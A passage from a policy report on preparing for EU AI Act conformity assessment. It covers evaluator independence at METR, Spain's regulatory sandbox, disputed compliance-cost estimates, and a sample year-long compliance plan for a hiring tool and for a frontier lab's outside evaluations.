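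Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses. An evaluator with deep access to several rival developers would be an attractive target. On-site work reduces this risk because the secrets can stay on the developer's premises. The risk of theft does not justify keeping merely embarrassing evidence from the public.

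The hardest objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they test. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. Some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR's published criticism shows that it is willing to contradict Anthropic, but Anthropic could still withdraw that authority. An unpaid evaluator has reason to fear losing its access, much as Gujarat's auditors had reason to fear losing their next contract.

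### How the practice compares with the EU code

METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, half the 20 that the Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations. This does not prove a breach, because the Code allows exceptions and METR also received a good deal of information from Anthropic. However, Anthropic's right to edit METR's summaries is hard to reconcile with METR being an independent evaluator. The Code's signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, but that promise covers those who test a model after its release, so it does not resolve this concern.

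In other respects, the newest arrangements go further than the Code, which ties outside evaluation to the release of a particular model. METR and Apollo now also examine training and internal use. But their work covers only some of the Code's four main risks. Anthropic works with another evaluator, SecureBio, on biological risks.

For models on the EU market, the Commission could use its power to demand documents and ask Anthropic for the unpublished evidence that METR saw.

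## How developers prepare for assessment, 2022 to 2028

Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own products, so preparation is nearly the whole assessment for them. Researchers published a procedure for this in 2022, and Spain has since supervised a practice run with 11 real systems. Cost estimates range from about €10,000 to €400,000, mostly because they cover different things.

### Trial assessments

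*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022), from Oxford, was an early attempt to turn the Commission's 2021 draft law into a working procedure. It gives 91 pages of instructions for assessing an AI system. A company that follows them reviews each stage of the system's life and fills in a summary datasheet for the EU's public database. The company can also give customers a scorecard, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Complying with future AI regulations in Europe*.

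Companies needed help to use the capAI procedure, so a student, van Schaik, explored in a thesis how to turn it into software. The researchers were still validating capAI with firms when artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Assessment* described it. The procedure predates the final Act, so a provider could not rely on it today.

In April 2025 Spain launched the EU's first AI regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies develop and test a system before sale, to try out the requirements on real products. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), reported that the Spanish companies behind 12 high-risk systems received training and advice. The programme drew 44 applications, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service. Participants first learned what the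 law requires, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally had to show that they complied. Eleven systems finished in June 2026, and the ministry did not explain what happened to the twelfth.

The most useful result for other companies is probably the set of technical guides that the ministry promised in *The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service launches the first call* (2024). They include AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline* and an introduction with invented examples of high-risk systems. AESIA published them in December 2025, before the amendment, so readers need to check the dates and some of the wording against the current law.

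The ministry's closing announcement contains no results for individual systems, so outsiders cannot learn which requirements caused the most trouble, how many systems initially failed a requirement, or what the corrections cost. The participants were volunteers with public advisers, so an ordinary company may find the work harder. Someone from an eight-person firm told Sifted, a news site about start-ups, that the firm had no lawyers. Justo Hidalgo of the Spanish technology lobby Adigital expected a long and expensive process and suggested a subsidy.

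### What companies told the Commission

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposed amendment, describes a survey of companies that had promised to meet some of the Act's requirements early. The survey ran from 16 to 30 September 2025 and drew 44 responses. About half came from companies with more than 750 employees, a quarter from companies with 10 to 249, and a quarter from companies with fewer than 10. Unclear requirements and missing guidance were a problem for 75% of respondents, and late standards for 52.5%. About 72% thought a single platform for guidance and tools would help most.

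The Commission also questioned smaller companies that autumn and received 106 replies. The most common difficulty, at 30%, was uncertainty about which rules applied. Another 18% had trouble finding standards or guidance, and 13% were unsure which authority was responsible for them.

Neither set of results shows how many companies had a finished technical file or a working quality system, so both are better evidence of obstacles than of readiness. The first group had volunteered to start early and was probably ahead of most. Companies were also lobbying for a delay, which gave them a reason to stress the difficulties. But the two groups complained about much the same things, and the standards really were late.

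### Why the cost estimates differ

A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. In its own impact assessment that year, the Commission estimated a maximum of about €10,000 for a company that already follows standard business procedures. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500 for some systems.

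The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the technology policy institute ITIF, reached far higher figures. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, estimated that a small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. An EU official told Tech Monitor that this number came from an expert on medical devices and was the most that a company of 100 people might pay to build a quality management system from scratch.

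The Commission left the cost of a quality system out of its estimate. Its staff argued that most companies making AI already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). This may be true of medical device makers, but it is doubtful for a young company that sells recruitment software. The Commission's figure could therefore omit that company's largest expense.

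CEPS (2021), the think tank that worked on the original study, objected that Mueller had apparently reached the €31 billion total by applying the 17% to all investment in AI, whereas the study assumed that only about 10% of systems would bear the cost. With that correction alone, the total falls to €3.1 billion over five years, or €620 million a year. That is close to the top of the Commission's range, €600 million a year, so much of the dispute was about how many systems would be high-risk.

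Industry groups still cite high cost figures. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, says the Commission estimated a smaller company's costs at up to €319,000 at the start and €150,000 a year afterwards. An opinion article, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, cites a German AI Association study that puts annual operating costs at €300,000. It also lists more than €200,000 for certification, which a provider using internal control does not have to buy.

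In 2025 the Commission estimated that missing standards would raise costs by an average of 34%. This came from its survey of early adopters, where 20% of those answering expected an increase of more than 80%, 13.33% expected 50% to 80%, and 26.67% expected 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. The average can be reproduced like this:

(0.20 × 80) + (0.1333 × 65) + (0.2667 × 35) + (0.40 × 0) ≈ 34%

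The Commission seems to have counted everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Those who gave a figure expected an average increase of about 57%. With so few respondents, neither number is very reliable.

The European Commission acknowledges that there are no reliable calculations of compliance costs because most of the rules do not apply yet. A company planning its budget is better off asking whether it already has a quality system, how many high-risk products will share it, and which tests it would have run anyway.

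### A hiring tool, scheduled back from 2 December 2027

A hypothetical company with 180 employees sells software that reads job applications and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist. The software runs on a general-purpose model that the company rents from a larger developer. A redesigned version will go on sale on 2 December 2027, too late for the exemption for existing systems. The company could plan the year as follows:

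| When in 2027 | Task | What the company should have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| January | Classification | A signed note on the tool's purpose and why it is high-risk |
| January to February | Gap analysis | A list of requirements, the evidence for each and who will supply what is missing |
| January to March | Supplier contract | Written terms on information, test access and notice of changes |
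| February to September | Quality system | Procedures, and records showing that staff follow them |
| March | Test plan | Measures, pass marks and sample sizes |
| March to July | Data and bias records | Dated test results for each group of applicants |
| June to September | Technical file | The full documentation or the simplified form |
| October | Dry run | A list of faults found by people who did not build the tool |
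| November | Corrections and final checks | Declaration, CE mark and database entry |

The company should be able to classify its system quickly, because ranking applicants is a listed high-risk use and involves profiling. For the gap analysis, it can use the questions in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), such as whether the system is accurate and robust. It should support each answer with a dated record. The company may well find that its engineers ran many tests but saved few of the results.

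**Test plan.** The company has to decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. It also needs enough applications. Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of men and 18% of women. With n applications from each group, the margin of error for that difference, at 95% confidence, is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) ÷ n]

With 500 applications per group, the margin is about 4.9 percentage points, so the company could not tell a real gap of two points from chance. It would need about 3,000 per group for a margin of two points. The table allows five months because applications from smaller groups, such as people with disabilities, will take longer to collect.

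Even a real gap does not prove that the tool treats women unfairly, because the two groups may have applied with different qualifications. The company could also submit two versions of the same CV that differ only in the name or a career break, and compare the scores. A language model may score an identical CV differently each time, so each pair needs several runs.

A company needs sensitive personal data to check for differences by ethnicity or disability. A new Article 4a lets it use such data for this check if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once it has corrected the bias, and record why it was strictly necessary. The European Parliament and Council allowed this before the high-risk rules start so that providers could prepare.

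The ban on sharing makes testing harder for a company that rents its model. It could keep a list of applicants' ethnicity on its own computers and send only the CVs to the supplier, but a CV may mention a disability or a religious organisation. The company should remove such details first, or run the test where the supplier cannot see the data.

The company can build its quality system on EN 18286, the only standard with legal effect so far. It should start early, because if it adopted a procedure in November, it would have no evidence that anyone had followed it. The technical file needs room for late changes, because the standard on logs and human oversight is due on 30 May and the Commission's template for monitoring after sale is due on 2 September.

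A company using internal control can ask an independent reviewer to do a dry run, although the procedure does not require one. A colleague from another team could pick ten claims from the file at random and try to trace each to a dated record. For a reported test on 6,000 applications, the reviewer should be able to find those applications, identify the version of the tool and repeat the calculation. The reviewer should also run some new tests.

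If a fault turns up in October, the company has about a month to correct it. A problem in the rented model could take longer, so the company also needs a plan for launching late.

### What the company can demand from its supplier

The hiring company cannot look inside the model it rents. Article 25 helps somewhat, and the amendment to the article added technical access for testing.

When a tool is built on another company's model, paragraph 4 requires the two companies to have a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the tool's provider needs to comply fully. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how a developer that publishes its model openly could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads it.

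Paragraph 2 would apply if the company had instead taken a finished product, such as an office assistant, and changed its purpose to ranking applicants. The company would then become the provider of a high-risk system. The assistant's original provider would have to cooperate closely, and in particular to supply, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
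- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

But this duty does not apply to the original provider if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious supplier can therefore avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms. Paragraph 4 has no such exception, though a supplier can still refuse to deal with companies that make hiring tools.

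The Act does not define "targeted" access. The hiring company could reasonably ask to run several thousand test applications on a fixed version of the model with constant settings. It is unlikely to get the model's weights, but it would not need them to compare shortlists.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. The amendment postponed Article 25, so the company can't invoke it for this tool until 2 December 2027, when its testing should already be over. Until then, it can use the model developer's existing duty under Article 53 to inform companies that build on the model. It has to negotiate for anything more, and a company with 180 employees has little bargaining power against one of the largest AI developers. It would do best to settle the terms before it chooses a model, while it can still go to another developer.

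The contract should also cover what happens after launch. If the supplier replaces the model in 2028, the tool may rank people differently and need a new assessment. Six months' notice would give the company time to repeat its tests. The company could also describe in its first technical file how it would test a replacement, although it is unclear whether the change would then count as planned. The Commission has promised guidelines on how responsibilities divide along the supply chain.

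### Simpler rules for smaller companies

The company has 180 employees, so it counts as medium-sized if its turnover is at most €50 million or its balance sheet is at most €43 million. If so, it may use the Commission's simplified form for the technical file. The amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, which are larger companies with fewer than 750 employees.

The company may also simplify parts of its quality system. The 2024 Act allowed this only for companies with fewer than ten employees, but Article 63 now allows it for all small and medium-sized companies that have no partner or linked enterprises. If an industrial group bought 30% of the hiring company, the company would normally lose this option but could still use the form. The Commission must issue guidelines on which parts can be simplified. A shorter file would still need the results for each group of applicants.

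The savings look modest. The Commission estimated that the form would save a small mid-cap €2,000 per system, and that 1,250 such companies would benefit. Its stated assumptions actually give a smaller number. It started from 38,000 small mid-caps and assumed that 41% use AI, a third of those also develop it, and a tenth of those make high-risk systems:

38,000 × 0.41 × ⅓ × 0.10 ≈ 520 companies

### Sandboxes and tests with real applicants

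The hiring company could prepare for assessment in a regulatory sandbox, as the Spanish participants did. At the end, authorities give each participant a written report that market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take into account favourably. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for breaches during the programme, but it remains liable for any harm it causes. Access is generally free for small and medium-sized companies.

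Few companies will be able to complete a sandbox programme before the high-risk rules start. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open a sandbox, only four months before that date, and Spain's programme took 14 months. In August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running and five other states were setting theirs up, according to a count cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, plans new calls for applicants under a bill the government approved in May 2026.

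The AI Office may open an EU sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. The European Commission planned it for 2028. The hiring tool would not qualify, because the tool and its model come from different companies and the tool is not part of a very large platform.

Under Article 60, a provider can also test a system on real people outside a sandbox. The amendment extended this from the uses in Annex III to products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for cars, aircraft and other products in Section B of Annex I.

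The hiring company might ask two employers to try the tool from April to July 2027. Recruiters would first choose their own shortlist and only then compare it with the tool's. The company would have to meet these conditions, among others:

1. It submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority. If it hears nothing within 30 days, it can go ahead, unless national law requires explicit permission.
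2. It obtains informed consent from the applicants, who can withdraw at any time without suffering for it.
3. Qualified people supervise the test and can reverse or ignore whatever the tool recommends.
4. The test lasts no longer than six months, with one possible extension of six months.

Such a test can expose problems that old applications would not reveal, such as recruiters changing their minds when they see the ranking. But applicants may fear that refusing will hurt their chances, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. In a country that has yet to appoint a market surveillance authority, the company would also have nobody to send its plan to.

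### Voluntary outside audits

The company could hire an outside auditor for the dry run. A favourable report might reassure employers deciding whether to buy the tool, but it would not replace the company's own declaration or give the tool a presumption of conformity.

The value of an external audit depends on what the auditor does. An auditor who only reads the technical file is likely to miss whatever the company failed to test. Repeating a random sample of the tests is closer to the back-checks of pollution audits in Gujarat. The company would also learn more if it agreed in advance to the auditor's fee and right to publish, whatever the result. Because of the limits on sharing sensitive data, the auditor may have to write the test and let the company's staff run it.

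Testing methods are still immature in some areas. In March 2025, Biometric Update's *EU AI Act's impact on businesses inspires simplification efforts* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute considered the evaluation of AI risks an "emerging science" that was not ready to support safety certificates. The institute mainly studies frontier models, and finding out whether a model would help someone build a weapon is much harder than counting how often a hiring tool shortlists women.

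### How a frontier laboratory prepares

A developer of frontier models that has signed the Code of Practice prepares for outside evaluators, not for a list of requirements. It too can count back from a date, in this case the release of its model. The Code suggests 20 business days of testing, and the other periods here are only illustrative:

| Weeks before release | Task |
|---|---|
| 19 to 11 | Find evaluators and agree contracts |
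| 11 to 7 | Check security, set up accounts and try out the test environment |
| 7 to 3 | Evaluators test the model |
| 3 to 0 | Respond to the findings and test any changes |

The laboratory should settle early who may publish what, because an argument over redactions is harder to resolve fairly after an embarrassing result. Its contract with the evaluators should also let them say publicly if the laboratory narrows their access, as Apollo's terms with OpenAI do.

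If evaluators test a version of the model without safeguards, the laboratory has to protect that version from theft and keep the tests away from real targets. A trial run of the test environment could reveal a configuration error like the one in the Claude tests. If the laboratory changes the model after testing starts, it should tell the evaluators and record which version each result concerns.

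For every serious finding, a developer could record the evaluator's evidence, who decided how to respond, what changed and whether a new test confirmed the improvement. If it rejects a recommendation, it should write down why before release. The AI Office has already begun to ask about such follow-up, and a developer without records would have to reconstruct its reasons months later.

The hiring company would gain little from these tests if it rented the laboratory's model. Evaluators who test whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks do not usually check whether it ranks women lower than men, so the company would still have to run its own tests on job applications.
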